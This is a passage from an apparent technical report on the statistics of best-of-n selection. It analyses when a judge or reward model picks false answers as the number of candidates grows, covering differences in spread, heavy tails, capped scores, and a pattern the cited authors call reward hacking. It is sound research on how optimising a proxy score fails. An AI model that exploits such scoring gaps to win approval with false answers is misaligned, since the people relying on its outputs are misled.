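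The score at which the tail odds become even explains the last column. Setting (1/9)·exp(δs − δ²/2) equal to 1 gives

s = log(9)/δ + δ/2,

or 2.7 spreads above the false mean for δ = 1, 4.6 for δ = 0.5 and 11.1 for δ = 0.2. Halving the edge roughly doubles the score required, and since the share of candidates above s falls like e^(−s²/2), the number of candidates needed grows enormously.

A quick estimate of that number is the batch size at which, on average, one candidate scores above the even-odds score. This gives about 130 for δ = 1, 310,000 for δ = 0.5 and 8 × 10²⁷ for δ = 0.2. These estimates are somewhat too high because the winner's average score is a little above the level that one candidate in n exceeds. The table's figures correct for this, but they assume that exactly one tenth of the answers in every batch are true. If each candidate instead has a one-tenth chance of being true,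 the table's figure for δ = 1 rises from about 70 to about 80, since some batches contain very few true answers. The other two figures barely change.

The figure of 4 × 10²⁷ is unreliable as a forecast because it assumes that both groups follow a bell curve out to 11 spreads above the mean, where no one has data. But it does show that the limiting result is irrelevant in practice when the edge is small. In pools of 10,000 answers per problem, the size Yano and colleagues used, the true share is still only 19 percent with an edge of 0.2 and 42 percent with an edge of 0.5.

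The approximate formulas give similar results. With δ = 0.2, the Gumbel expression above gives 17, 21 and 24 percent at 100, 10,000 and a million candidates, compared with exact shares of 15, 19 and 22 percent. These estimates are slightly too high because √(2 log n) overstates the winner's score.

A formula from *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) is more accurate. Faria and Smith show that, under what they call strong assumptions, best-of-n behaves like a reweighting of the language model's answers. Each answer's probability is multiplied by exp(strength × score), where the strength grows with n. For scores with a spread of 1, the strength is b_n, calculated for the size of the largest group of answers. Reweighting the two bell curves gives odds of (k/m)·exp(δ·b_n), or true shares of 15, 19 and 22 percent, which match the exact results after rounding. Faria and Smith use the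 formula to explain why best-of-n has no fixed target and moves further from the model's ordinary answers as n grows. The formula also shows that when the spreads are equal, the true share changes slowly as n grows, because b_n only doubles between 100 candidates and a million.

### How the ratio and the edge trade off

If both groups are equally spread and true answers have any positive edge, a false answer can be the more likely winner only if false answers outnumber true ones. With equal numbers of each, a true answer wins more than half the time at every n, because the best true score tends to be higher than the best false one. The ratio of true to false answers multiplies the odds that a true answer wins.

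To have an even chance of winning, false answers must outnumber true ones by more as the true answers' edge, δ, grows. In a batch of 100, the required ratio of false to true answers is about 1.7 to one when δ is 0.2, about 3.4 to one when δ is 0.5, and about ten to one when δ is 1. These ratios rise slowly as the batch grows.

On very hard questions, even a good judge usually picks a false answer. Suppose that one answer in a hundred is true and the edge is one full spread, so that true answers win 76 percent of pairs. In a batch of 100 with a single true answer, that answer comes first about 8 percent of the time. That is eight times the rate for a random pick, but the winner is still false 92 percent of the time. If the proportion of true answers stays the same, a batch needs about 1.5 million candidates before the winner is as likely to be true as false, compared with about 70 when one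 answer in ten is true. Questions this hard do occur, as Iyengar's measured solve rates showed.

On easier questions, where most answers are true, best-of-n may return a true answer nearly every time with the same judge and the same edge. The edge measures how well the judge separates the two groups, while k/m depends on the question and on who or what writes the answers. A better writer can therefore raise the share of true answers among the top-scoring ones even if the judge stays the same. For example, raising the overall share of true answers from one in ten to one in four triples k/m from 1/9 to 1/3. If the edge is small, this roughly triples the odds of a true winner at a given n.

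Increasing the edge also improves the odds far more than drawing more candidates. With nine false answers per true one and 100 candidates, raising the edge δ from 0.2 to 0.5 doubles the odds that the winner is true, from about 0.18 to 0.37. Doubling the odds with δ still at 0.2 would require raising the winner's score by log(2)/0.2, or about 3.5 spreads, which takes roughly half a billion candidates.

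Reducing the noise in the scores increases the edge, measured in spreads. If all the scatter within each group comes from independent errors in judging, averaging four judgments of each answer halves the spread and doubles δ. If δ was 0.5, the share of true answers at the top in a batch of 100 rises from 27 to 53 percent. Drawing 400 candidates and judging each once requires the same number of judgments but raises the share only to about 31 percent. The calculation assumes that repeated judgments don't repeat the same mistake. If a false answer scores well because it is persuasive, the same judge is likely to find it persuasive again, and averaging won't remove that part of its score.

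## What happens when false answers vary more in approval than true ones?

If false answers' approval scores are even slightly more spread out than true answers' scores, adding candidates eventually makes the top-scoring answer less likely to be true, and that probability tends to zero. A larger average advantage for true answers only delays this. When both groups' scores are equally spread, adding candidates always makes the top-scoring answer more likely to be true, though the improvement is slow.

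The growth of the two best scores explains why. For scores on a bell curve, the best of n lies roughly √(2 log n) spreads above the mean. Let μ_T and μ_F be the two means. The best true score is then near μ_T + σ_T√(2 log n) and the best false score near μ_F + σ_F√(2 log n), so the best false score leads by about

(σ_F − σ_T)·√(2 log n) − δ.

The edge δ is fixed, while the first term grows without limit as n increases. This holds even when most answers are true. If one answer in 100 is false, the false group contains n/100 answers, and dividing n by 100 only subtracts a constant from log n. Both best scores also vary less from batch to batch as n increases, so chance is increasingly unlikely to overcome the growing lead. This would matter in practice if, for example, false answers ranged from obvious blunders to persuasive errors.

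### The wider group takes over the tail

Hill and Fox (2022), in *Extreme Tail Ratios and Overrepresentation among Subpopulations with Normal Distributions*, prove a general version of this. They show that for two groups with different normal distributions, the share of one group above a cutoff divided by the share of the other always tends to infinity or to zero as the cutoff rises. If the spreads differ, the group with the larger spread dominates both tails, whatever the means are. If the spreads are equal, the group with the higher mean dominates the upper tail. The sizes of the groups don't matter in the limit. In any mixture of finitely many different normal groups, a single group makes up nearly all of the far upper tail.

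Small differences in spread matter even at ordinary cutoffs. In one example, the first group has a mean of 100 and a spread of 10, and the second has a mean of 101 and a spread of 11. A member of the second group is 3.1 times as likely to exceed 130. Part of this comes from the second group's higher mean, but if we swap the means and keep the spreads, a member of the wider group is still about 1.7 times as likely to exceed 130.

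For true and false answers, we can see the takeover in the tail odds. If s is a score measured from the false mean, then

tail odds at s = (k/m) · (σ_F/σ_T) · exp( s²/(2σ_F²) − (s − δ)²/(2σ_T²) ).

Here the squares of s no longer cancel. When σ_F exceeds σ_T, the exponent is a parabola that opens downwards, so the odds rise with the score, peak, and then fall towards zero. The peak is at s = δσ_F²/(σ_F² − σ_T²), where the odds are

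(k/m) · (σ_F/σ_T) · exp( δ²/(2(σ_F² − σ_T²)) ).

A wider false group therefore puts a ceiling on how strongly a high score can indicate truth.

*Variance matters more than mean in the extremes* illustrates the same rise and fall with an equal mixture of two groups. The narrow group has mean 0 and variance 1, and the wide one has mean −2 and variance 10. The wide group makes up half of the whole mixture but only about 31 percent of the values above −1, where the narrow group's higher mean matters more. Above 3, the wide group makes up about 98 percent of the values.

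The reweighting formula of Faria and Smith, exp(t × score) with a strength t that grows with n, also shows why spread matters more than the mean when n is large. If a group's scores are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the formula multiplies the group's weight by exp(μt + σ²t²/2). In the exponent, the mean is multiplied by t and the variance by t²/2, so the mean matters more when selection is weak and the variance when it is strong.

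### A worked case

In this example, true answers average δ = 0.5 more approval than false ones, the spreads are σ_T = 1 and σ_F = 1.25, and each candidate is true with probability one half. The true answer gets more approval in 62 percent of true-false pairs. The middle column of the table shows the probability that the most-approved candidate is true, computed by numerical integration of the exact formula. The last column shows the same probability with only the spreads swapped.

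| Candidates | False answers wider (σ_F = 1.25, σ_T = 1) | True answers wider (σ_T = 1.25, σ_F = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 56% |
| 4 | 58% | 64% |
| 8 | 58% | 72% |
| 16 | 56% | 80% |
| 60 | 50% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 19% | 99.7% |
| 1 million | 4% | 99.99% |

With two candidates, the win rate is the same in both cases because it depends on σ_T² + σ_F², which is equal in both. A two-candidate trial therefore can't distinguish a judge that becomes nearly perfect as candidates are added from one that becomes worse than a coin toss.

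When false answers vary more in approval than true ones, the chance that the most-approved answer is true peaks at 58.4 percent, with five candidates. The gain is small because at any given score, at most 61 percent of answers are true. That maximum occurs at a score of 1.39, around the 84th percentile of all answers. The chance that the most-approved answer is true is an average of these percentages over the scores it could have, so it can't exceed 61 percent for any number of candidates. Above a score of 2.96, which fewer than one candidate in 100 reaches, an answer is more likely false than true. The most-approved answer becomes more likely false than true at 63 candidates.

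The order of the average best scores also reverses as the number of answers grows. With five answers of each kind, the best true answer averages 1.66 and the best false one 1.45. With 500 of each, the best true answer averages 3.54 and the best false one 3.80.

If only one answer in ten were true, the tail odds would still peak at a score of 1.39, because k/m multiplies the odds at every score equally. But the ceiling on the true share would drop from 61 to 15 percent. The mix of answers affects how high the true share can get much more than it affects how many candidates it takes to get there.

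### Three limits and four patterns

Yano and colleagues classify the possible outcomes of best-of-n as n grows. They approximate each group's best score by a centre plus random variation on some scale, as in the Gumbel limit, and compare the gap between the centres with the scales. The true share tends to 1 if this relative gap grows without limit in favour of true answers, to 0 if it grows without limit in favour of false ones, and to a value in between if it settles at a finite value, a regime they call critical.

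For bell curves, the gap is roughly 2(σ_T/σ_F − 1)·log n in units of the false group's scale, so its sign depends only on which group has the wider spread. If the spreads are equal, this term vanishes and the edge determines the outcome, as in the previous section. The critical regime requires equal means and equal spreads, which means the judge can't tell true answers from false ones at all. Yano and colleagues expect this to be very rare in practice.

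The limit describes only large n. At small n, the pairwise win rate determines whether a second candidate helps, and for bell curves the answer depends on the sign of δ. Combining the limit with the sign of δ gives four patterns.

| Higher mean | Wider spread | Second candidate | Very many candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True, or equal | Helps | True share tends to 1 |
| False | True | Hurts | True share tends to 1 |
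| True | False | Helps | True share tends to 0 |
| False | False, or equal | Hurts | True share tends to 0 |

Yano and colleagues call the third pattern "reward hacking", a term for cases where optimising a score produces bad results that score well. The worked case and the running example both show this pattern.

This classification fixes only the start and end of each curve, so in principle the true share could rise and fall several times in between. For bell curves, the tail odds follow a parabola, so they change direction at most once. By the shape-transfer theorem of Gui and colleagues, the true share at the top then also changes direction at most once as n grows. In the third pattern, it must therefore have a single peak.

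### What n* locates

For that pattern, Yano and colleagues also offer an estimate of where the trouble starts. They set the leading approximations to the two best scores equal, μ_T + σ_T√(2 log n) = μ_F + σ_F√(2 log n), and solve for n:

n* = exp( δ² / (2(σ_F − σ_T)²) ).

In the worked case, the formula gives e², or about 7.4 candidates. That is close to the peak at five and far from the crossover at 63, which is odd because the formula is supposed to give the point where the best false score equals the best true one.

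The equation gives the right score at which the best true and false answers draw level, but the wrong number of candidates needed to reach it. Let z = δ/(σ_F − σ_T), which is 2 here. The score z spreads above the mean is the same for both groups, since 0.5 + 2 × 1 and 0 + 2 × 1.25 both equal 2.5. For any given top fraction, the cutoff score is higher among true answers if the cutoffs are below 2.5, and higher among false answers if they are above it. So the best scores draw level once each group is large enough for its best member to lie about two spreads above the group's mean.

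In a bell curve, a share Φ̄(2) = 2.3 percent lies more than two spreads above the mean, which is one answer in 44. Each group therefore needs 44 candidates to contain one such answer on average, or 88 in all. The formula for n* gives only 7.4 candidates because it assumes that the best of n lies √(2 log n) spreads above the mean, which overstates the maximum. Including the second term of the centre b_n from the previous section gives 39 per group, close to the correct 44.

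Medians give a still better estimate of the crossover. The best of k answers has an even chance of scoring more than two spreads above its group's mean when (1 − Φ̄(2))^k = 1/2, which gives k = 30. With 30 answers in each group, both best scores have a median of 2.5, and each side wins about half the time. This puts the crossover at 60 answers in all, close to the exact value of 63. The running example has z = 1 and reaches the crossover much earlier, at four answers of each kind, where the true share is about 50 percent.

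In the worked case, n* falls near the peak by coincidence. Doubling the edge to 1 while keeping the spreads the same moves the two apart.

| | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| n* | 7.4 | 2,981 |
| Highest true share | 58% at 5 candidates | 74% at about 30 |
| True share near n* | 58% | 63% |
| Best scores have equal medians | 60 candidates | 44,000 |
| Crossover | 63 candidates | about 47,000 |

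With δ = 1, n* is about a hundred times the number of candidates that maximizes the true share, and drawing n* candidates lowers that share by 11 percentage points from its maximum. The true share starts to fall long before the best true and false scores become equal, because new winners become less likely to be true than the ones they replace while both are still more likely to be true than false.

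Yano and colleagues say that n* marks, to leading order, where the false maximum catches up with the true one, and that it isn't the exact optimum. In their simulations with bell-shaped scores, it agreed well with the observed best number of candidates, but the table shows that this agreement can't hold for all edges and spreads. Yano and colleagues also give a version that accounts for the size of each group, but with equal groups it only doubles n* to 14.8. Gui and colleagues distinguish whether best-of-n performance starts to fall, where it does, and how fast. For bell curves, comparing the spreads is enough to tell whether it falls, but n* only roughly indicates where, which matters for any stopping rule based on it.

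The limit is relevant in practice only when the ratio z is small. With equal numbers of true and false candidates, the best true and false scores become equal at about 1,000 candidates for z = 3, 44,000 for z = 4 and 5 million for z = 5. If false answers were only 5 percent more spread out than true ones and δ were 0.5, z would be 10, and the scores would become equal at about 10²³ candidates. The theorem would still hold, but nobody would ever generate enough candidates for a false answer to become the more likely winner.

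### How fast the true share falls

Let r be the larger spread divided by the smaller, and suppose for now that the means are equal. The best false score lies some u spreads above the mean. Ignoring factors that change slowly, e^(−u²/2) is about 1/n, because roughly one answer in n gets that far. Measured in the true answers' smaller spread, the same score is ru spreads above the mean. A single true answer beats it with probability of about e^(−r²u²/2), or n^(−r²). Since the number of true answers is proportional to n, the chance that any of them wins shrinks like

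n · n^(−r²) = n^(−(r² − 1)).

Yano and colleagues derive this exponent in an appendix for the reverse case, where true answers vary more in approval and false ones disappear. In their main text, they use the Gumbel limit instead and get a different exponent, 2(r − 1).

The Gumbel limit goes wrong because it treats the tail as exponential. Near u spreads above the mean, a bell curve's tail falls by a factor of e for every 1/u of a spread. The limit applies this rate over the whole distance from the best true score to the best false one, which is (r − 1)u true spreads, and this gives e^(−(r−1)u²), or n^(−2(r−1)). But a real bell curve's tail falls at an increasing rate as the score rises. The limit's exponent of n therefore differs from the correct one by exactly (r − 1)², because the limit drops the term x²/(4 log n). For a fixed x, that term shrinks as n grows, but here x is about 2(r − 1)·log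 n, so the term grows and no increase in n makes the approximation accurate.

The Gumbel limit's error is small when the spreads are similar. For r = 1.25, the exponent is 0.5 in the Gumbel limit and 0.5625 in the exact calculation. Yano and colleagues report that their simulations follow the Gumbel version well, but exponents that close would be hard to distinguish in simulations over a limited range of n. For r = 2, the exponents are 2 and 3. Ignoring slower factors, ten times as many candidates would therefore divide the losing group's chance by 100 according to the Gumbel limit and by 1,000 according to the exact calculation.

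Those slower factors are large at any realistic n. In the worked case, going from 10,000 candidates to a million divides the true share by 4.7, whereas the exponent of 0.5625 alone would divide it by 13. Most of the difference comes from the true answers' edge in mean approval. With equal means, the true share at a million candidates would be 0.3 percent instead of 4.1 percent. An edge of δ, measured in units of the true answers' spread, multiplies the true share by about exp(rδ√(2 log n) − δ²/2). This factor grows with n, but more slowly than any fixed power of n, so the edge can raise the true share more than tenfold without changing the exponent.

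For an actual estimate, a fuller version of the appendix formula works better than the exponent. With true and false exchanged to fit the present case, it reads

true share at the top ≈ Γ(1 + r²) · k · Φ̄(r·u_m − δ/σ_T),

where u_m is the number of spreads that one false answer in m exceeds, and the gamma function Γ(1 + r²) is a constant, about 1.39 for r = 1.25. At a million candidates this gives 4.9 percent, against the exact 4.1.

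### How many true answers would keep up

If each true answer beats the best of m false ones with probability of about m^(−r²), then true answers can stay competitive only if their number grows like m^(r²). Zhang and colleagues prove the exact version for equal means. They take n₁ scores with a spread of 1 and n₂ scores with a larger spread σ. The narrower group's chance of having the highest score tends to a value strictly between 0 and 1 if and only if

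n₁ ≈ C · n₂^(σ²) · (log n₂)^(−(σ² − 1)/2)

for some positive constant C. A larger C gives the narrower group a better chance. If n₁ grows more slowly than this, the narrower group's chance tends to 0, and if it grows faster, it tends to 1. The logarithm appears because a bell curve's tail is slightly thinner than e^(−u²/2), which makes the best of the wider group a little easier to beat.

In this report's terms, n₁ is the number of true answers, n₂ is the number of false ones, and σ is σ_F/σ_T. The table uses σ = 1.25 and shows how many true answers are needed for the highest score among them to have the same median as the highest score among the false answers, so that each side wins about half the time.

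| False answers | True answers needed, equal means | True answers needed, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 110 | 30 |
| 100 | 660 | 140 |
| 10,000 | 730,000 | 69,000 |
| 1 million | 870 million | 44 million |

A language model that answers one question repeatedly produces true and false answers in a roughly constant ratio, so it can't keep meeting this requirement as the number of answers grows. If true and false answers had equal mean approval, 79 percent of the answers would have to be true in the first row and 99.9 percent in the last. The edge reduces the number of true answers needed by a factor of about 4 in the first row and 20 in the last, but it doesn't change the power σ², so the required share of true answers still rises from 50 to 98 percent.

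The number of true answers needed rises steeply as the ratio of spreads grows. If false answers are twice as spread out as true ones and the means are equal, it takes about 500 true answers to match ten false ones, and about 1.6 million to match a hundred.

Zhang and colleagues checked the theorem by simulation for spreads of 1.2, 1.5 and 2, with 100,000 trials for each setting. The results approached the predicted limits. They also tested the theorem on unexplained month-to-month variations in temperature at weather stations in the United States, which they divided into a low-variance and a high-variance group. The winning frequencies settled near the predictions even though the data aren't exactly normal. But the high-variance samples had at most 150 members, so this test gives little evidence about the far tail.

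The paper extends the theorem to several groups with different spreads, each with its own size requirement, because false answers may not form a single group. Suppose that 98 percent of answers are true and 2 percent are false, and that the false ones have the same mean approval but twice the spread. In a batch of 500, the most-approved answer is false about 48 percent of the time. The false answers would hardly affect a judge's average performance, since they are rare and their average approval is no higher than that of the true ones.

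### When true answers vary more

If true answers vary more in approval than false ones, the effect reverses by the same mathematics. The last column of the first table shows the true share rising from 56 percent with two candidates to 98 percent with a thousand. The share tends to 1 as the number of candidates n grows, even if false answers vastly outnumber true ones, because the ratio of false to true answers only shifts log n by a constant.

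More candidates also help much more than they do with equal spreads, where the odds of a true winner grow more slowly than any power of n. Here the chance of a false winner shrinks like n^(−(r² − 1)), and faster if the edge is positive. The judge is still far worse than a perfect one, whose failure rate falls exponentially with n.

When true answers vary more in approval, selection can favor them even if their mean is lower. Suppose δ = −0.5, so that false answers score higher on average, with σ_T = 1.25 and σ_F = 1. With equal shares of true and false candidates, this is the worked case with the labels exchanged, so each figure is 100 percent minus the earlier one. The true share falls from 50 percent with one candidate to 42 percent with five, returns to 50 percent at 63, and reaches 67 percent at 1,000 and 96 percent at a million. Someone who tried this judge with five or ten candidates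 would conclude that selection does harm and stop, although the same judge would select mostly true answers with enough candidates.

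## What changes when approval scores do not follow a bell curve?

The limits in the last two sections depend on the bell curve's thin tail. With thicker tails, the advantage of true answers can matter very little among the highest scores, and extra candidates then stop helping. To separate the effect of the tail from the effect of spread, suppose a false answer's score is an error drawn from some distribution, and a true answer's score is δ plus an error drawn from the same distribution. Only the shape of that distribution changes from case to case.

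### The limiting odds

Let f be the density of the errors. A true answer scores s when its error is s − δ, and a false one when its error is s. The tail odds are therefore (k/m) · f(s − δ)/f(s).

Let ψ(t) be the rate at which the logarithm of f falls at t. The logarithm of f(s − δ)/f(s) is the total fall between s − δ and s, which is the integral of ψ over that interval. For a bell curve with a spread of 1, ψ(t) = t, and the integral is the familiar δs − δ²/2. In general, if ψ(t) approaches some value λ as t grows, the total fall approaches λδ, and

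limiting odds = (k/m) · exp(λδ).

As n grows, the winner comes from ever higher scores, so the share of true answers among the top scores approaches the share given by these odds. Gui and colleagues prove this in their hazard trichotomy. A very high score requires a large error in the answer's favor, but a true answer can reach the same score as a false one with an error smaller by δ. The number λ measures how much more common the smaller error is, per point of score.

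For errors that follow a bell curve, λ is infinite and the true share approaches 1 in the limit. For errors with exponential tails, λ is finite and positive, so the true share levels off between the base rate (the share of true answers among all candidates) and 1. For heavier tails, λ is zero and the true share returns to the base rate. Exponential tails are the exact boundary, since if the density falls like exp(−t^β), λ is infinite for β above 1, equal to 1 for β = 1, and zero for β below 1.

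The table compares one example of each kind. The *Laplace distribution* consists of two exponential tails back to back. *Student's t-distribution* with three degrees of freedom is roughly bell-shaped, but its tail probability falls only as 1/s³. All three distributions have a spread of 1, δ is 0.5, and each candidate is true with probability 0.1. The figures come from integrating the exact formula.

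| Error shape | λ | Errors above 5 spreads | True answer wins a pair | 10 candidates | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | infinite | 1 in 3.5 million | 64% | 18% | 27% | 42% | 54% | 100% |
| Laplace | 1.41 | 1 in 2,400 | 67% | 18% | 18% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0 | 1 in 620 | 69% | 20% | 17% | 11% | 10% | 10% |

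The judge with the heaviest tails compares pairs most accurately and does best with ten candidates, but with a million it is no better than a random pick. At a fixed spread, a heavy-tailed distribution puts more scores close to the mean, where an advantage of half the spread often decides a comparison. It also produces rare, very large errors, and these determine the winner in a large batch.

For the Student judge, the factor exp(∫ψ) equals [(1 + s²)/(1 + (s − 0.5)²)]². It rises to 2.7 at a score of 1.3, then falls to 1.5 at a score of 5 and 1.2 at a score of 10. To score 10, a false answer needs an error of 10 and a true answer needs an error of 9.5. These errors are almost equally likely, so a score of 10 is very weak evidence of truth. The share of top-scoring answers that are true peaks at just over 20 percent with about 15 candidates, then declines as more candidates are added.

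### How soon a heavy tail matters

Gui and colleagues locate this peak for Student errors in general. With ν degrees of freedom, ψ rises until √ν scale units above the mean, then falls. When half of the answers are true, the best number of candidates is 5 for one degree of freedom, 11 for three and 22 to 24 for five. The size of the errors mostly affects the height of the peak and hardly moves it.

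After the peak, the advantage over a random pick shrinks like n^(−1/ν). With three degrees of freedom, halving it takes eight times as many candidates. With 30, it takes about a billion times as many, so the heavy tail doesn't matter in practice. Gui and colleagues found this pattern in simulations with up to 512 candidates, where answers varied continuously in quality instead of being true or false. With six or fewer degrees of freedom, quality peaked and then fell at every noise level they tried. With 30, quality must eventually fall back in theory, but it was still rising at 512 candidates, as it was for bell-shaped errors. Laplace errors never produced a clear decline.

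No decline occurs at any n if the logarithm of the error density is *concave*, which means that ψ never decreases. Bell curves, Laplace errors and the Gumbel distribution all satisfy this condition. Gui and colleagues also prove the converse, that if an error shape violates the condition, some edge makes the share of true answers fall as the score rises.

Even rare misreadings can break this condition. Suppose a judge has bell-shaped errors but misreads one answer in a thousand, true or false, and that a misread answer gets a heavy-tailed error. Nearly all extreme scores then come from misread answers, so λ is zero and the limiting share of selected answers that are true drops from 100 percent to the base rate. With ten candidates, the misreadings change this share by at most one percentage point, because 99 percent of batches contain no misread answers.

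Fitting standard curves to real scores doesn't settle which case applies either. Yano and colleagues fitted several shapes to reward-model scores for one language model's answers to mathematics problems. When a small Skywork reward model scored the correct answers, a skewed bell curve passed a goodness-of-fit test on 65 percent of problems, a skewed Student's t on 56 percent, the ordinary bell curve on 45 percent, Laplace on 23 percent and Gumbel on 15 percent. The low rates for Laplace and Gumbel are some evidence against the intermediate case. But a skewed bell curve has λ infinite and a skewed Student's t has λ zero, so the two shapes that passed most often of these five imply opposite limits for the same edge. The test measures fit across the whole sample, most of which lies in the middle.

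### Exponential tails and an exact formula

When λ is finite, the first few candidates provide nearly all of the benefit. For example, a Laplace distribution with a spread of 1 has λ = √2, so with Laplace errors and an edge of 0.2 spreads, the odds rise by a factor of exp(0.2 · √2), or about 1.33. If 10 percent of answers are true, the share of winners that are true approaches a limit of about 13 percent. The tail odds are exactly constant above the true answers' mean, and with only ten candidates the winner scores above that mean in more than 99 percent of batches. With bell-shaped errors, the share would keep rising slowly as candidates were added.

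A better judge can still raise the limit. If the judge's errors halve in size but their distribution keeps its shape, λ doubles and the factor of 1.33 is squared. The limit then rises from 13 to about 16 percent, which adding candidates could not achieve with the original judge.

If the scores themselves follow a Gumbel distribution, the integral for the true share has a closed form. Suppose a true answer scores x or less with probability exp(−e^(−(x−μ_T)/β)), and a false one has the same distribution with μ_F in place of μ_T. Here μ_T and μ_F are centres, and β is a common scale. Both means lie 0.577β above their centres, so μ_T − μ_F is still δ. The best of k true answers scores x or less with probability

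exp(−e^(−(x−μ_T)/β))^k = exp(−k·e^(μ_T/β) · e^(−x/β)).

The k true answers therefore behave like a single competitor with weight k·e^(μ_T/β), and the m false answers like one with weight m·e^(μ_F/β). Substituting both into the integral gives

P(top-scored answer is true) = k·e^(μ_T/β) / (k·e^(μ_T/β) + m·e^(μ_F/β)).

This is exact for every k and m. The calculation relies on the fact that the product of two Gumbel distribution functions with the same scale is another Gumbel distribution function, so the overall maximum has the same shape whichever group it comes from. Cao and Zhang (2020) use this property of the Gumbel distribution in *New extreme value theory for maxima of maxima* to study the highest value in a sample from several populations.

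The odds that the winner is true depend only on the ratio k/m and the edge δ/β. With one true answer in every ten and an edge of 0.2 spreads, the winner is true 12.6 percent of the time whether the batch has ten answers or a million, although the larger batch has a higher winning score.

### The Gumbel class contains all three cases

Normal, exponential and log-normal scores all belong to the Gumbel class, meaning that their rescaled maximum approaches a Gumbel distribution, but with a fixed edge they give three different answers for the true share. The formula therefore does not imply that the true share levels off for every distribution in this class. Even with normal scores, the share does not level off.

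The outcome depends on the scale a_n by which one divides the maximum to get the Gumbel limit. With the same errors in both groups and a fixed mix of true and false answers, the earlier argument for equally spread bell curves carries over, and the odds that the winner is true are roughly

(k/m) · exp(δ/a_n).

For normal errors, a_n tends to zero as n grows, so a fixed edge matters more and more. For exponential errors, a_n is 1 at every n, so the edge always multiplies the odds by e^δ. For log-normal errors, whose logarithm follows a standard bell curve, a_n grows from about 1.7 standard deviations at 100 candidates to more than 10 at a million. A fixed edge therefore becomes negligible, and the odds return to k/m.

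The log-normal distribution belongs to the Gumbel class despite its heavy tail. The highest of n log-normal values is the exponential of the highest of n normal values, so it is about e^(b_n + a_n·Z), where b_n and a_n are the centre and scale of the normal maximum and Z is a Gumbel variable. Since a_n tends to zero as n grows, the log-normal maximum is close to e^(b_n)·(1 + a_n·Z). Subtracting e^(b_n) and dividing by a_n·e^(b_n) leaves Z.

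The log-normal example is consistent with the fact that only the ranking of the scores matters. Taking logarithms of all the scores preserves their ranking, so log-normal scores give the same result as normal ones if the true answers' advantage is also the same after taking logarithms. This happens, for example, if being true adds a constant to the logarithm of the score and so multiplies the score by a constant factor. True answers then win in the limit. In the example above, being true adds a constant number of points to the score itself, so the advantage on the logarithmic scale shrinks towards zero as the score rises. On any scale, the result depends on whether the true answers' advantage is still large, relative to the scatter, among the highest scores.

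If both groups have the same error distribution, exponential and log-normal errors lead to Yano and colleagues' critical regime, in which the true share settles between 0 and 1, for any fixed edge. Yano and colleagues expect this regime to be very rare. The scaling law they prove for the Gumbel class doesn't apply to these cases, because it assumes that the gap between the two centres grows without limit relative to a_n.

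### Different tails in the two groups

So far, both groups have had the same error distribution. If false answers have a heavier tail than true ones, the most-approved answer is false in the limit, whatever the edge. According to Gui and colleagues, when densities fall like exp(−a·s^β), the group with the smaller β wins. If β is equal, the group with the smaller a, and so the wider spread, wins. The edge matters only if both β and a are equal. All bell curves have β = 2, so the group with the wider spread dominates the tail.

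Many heavy-tailed scores fall outside this family because their tails follow a power law, which puts them in the Fréchet class. The chance of a score above s is about K·s^(−α), where α is the *tail index* and a smaller α means a heavier tail. The best of n scores is typically near (Kn)^(1/α), so when α = 3, it doubles each time n grows eightfold. If true and false candidates have different tail indices, the group with the smaller index will typically have the top score when n is large, because its best score grows as a higher power of n.

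Cao and Zhang work out when neither group dominates. With K = 1 for both groups, the best scores among k true and m false answers stay comparable only if k^(1/α_T) and m^(1/α_F) keep a constant ratio, so k must grow like m^(α_T/α_F). If α_F is 3 and α_T is 4, competing with 1,000 false answers takes on the order of 10,000 true ones, and competing with a million takes on the order of 100 million. With the same exponents but equal numbers of true and false answers, the top-scoring answer is true about 10 percent of the time at 1,000 of each and about 1.2 percent at a million of each.

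If the indices are equal, a wider spread no longer makes a group almost certain to win. Multiplying a group's scores by r multiplies its K by r^α, so the odds that the top answer is true approach (k/m)·(σ_T/σ_F)^α. Suppose there are equal numbers of true and false answers, and the false answers' scores are 1.25 times as widely spread. The chance that the top answer is true then tends to zero roughly like n^(−0.56) with bell curves, and more slowly, like n^(−0.25), with exponential tails. With power-law tails and α = 3, it approaches 34 percent. Heavier tails reduce the value of an edge, but also the damage from a given ratio of spreads.

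The imbalance is greatest when one group's scores follow a power law and the other's follow a bell curve. Suppose the scores of true answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and false answers score above s with probability s^(−3). One in 1,000 false answers then scores above 10, compared with about one in 10²³ true answers. According to Cao and Zhang, the bell-curve group can still dominate, but only if its best score outgrows a power of m, the number of false answers. Because that best score grows like √(2 log k), where k is the number of true answers, k would have to grow exponentially in a power of m.

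### Scores with a ceiling

Many judges score on a scale with a maximum, such as 0 to 100, which rules out a power-law tail. The maxima of bounded scores usually follow the Weibull limit. If the highest score a true answer can get is lower than the highest score a false one can get, the top-scoring answer will almost always be false in a large enough batch, even if false answers rarely score that high. Suppose that no true answer ever scores above 95 and that one false answer in 1,000 does. A batch with 1,000 false answers then has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one that outscores every true answer. Likewise, if only true answers can reach the highest scores, the top-scoring answer in a large enough batch will almost always be true.

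When both groups have the same ceiling, the group with more of its scores near that ceiling wins. Suppose the chance of scoring within a distance d of the ceiling is about K·d^α for small d. A smaller α puts more scores near the ceiling, so the group with the smaller α wins in the limit. If α is the same for both, the odds approach k·K_T/(m·K_F). Cao and Zhang treat this case, as do Yano and colleagues, and the mathematics is very similar to that of the Fréchet case.

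Suppose that false answers' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, while true answers' scores have density 20x³(1 − x). True answers have a mean score of 0.67, compared with 0.5 for false ones, and a true answer outscores a false one in 67 percent of pairs. But the density of true answers' scores falls to zero at 1. For small d, the chance that a true answer scores within d of 1 is about 10d², compared with d for a false answer, so false answers are about ten times as common in the top hundredth of the scale. With ten answers of each kind, the highest-scoring answer is true 41 percent of the time. This falls to 13 percent with 100 of each and 2 percent with 1,000 of each.

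This could happen if the judge gives correct answers good but cautious marks and wrong answers anything from zero to full marks. On a coarse scale, such as one to five stars, many candidates would tie at the maximum.

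## Is a false winner a regressional or an extremal Goodhart effect?

The top-scored answer can be false because true answers are rare, false answers' scores vary more, the judge occasionally makes huge errors, or the judge fails on unusual answers. Goodhart's law loosely covers all four cases, but they work differently and need different remedies.

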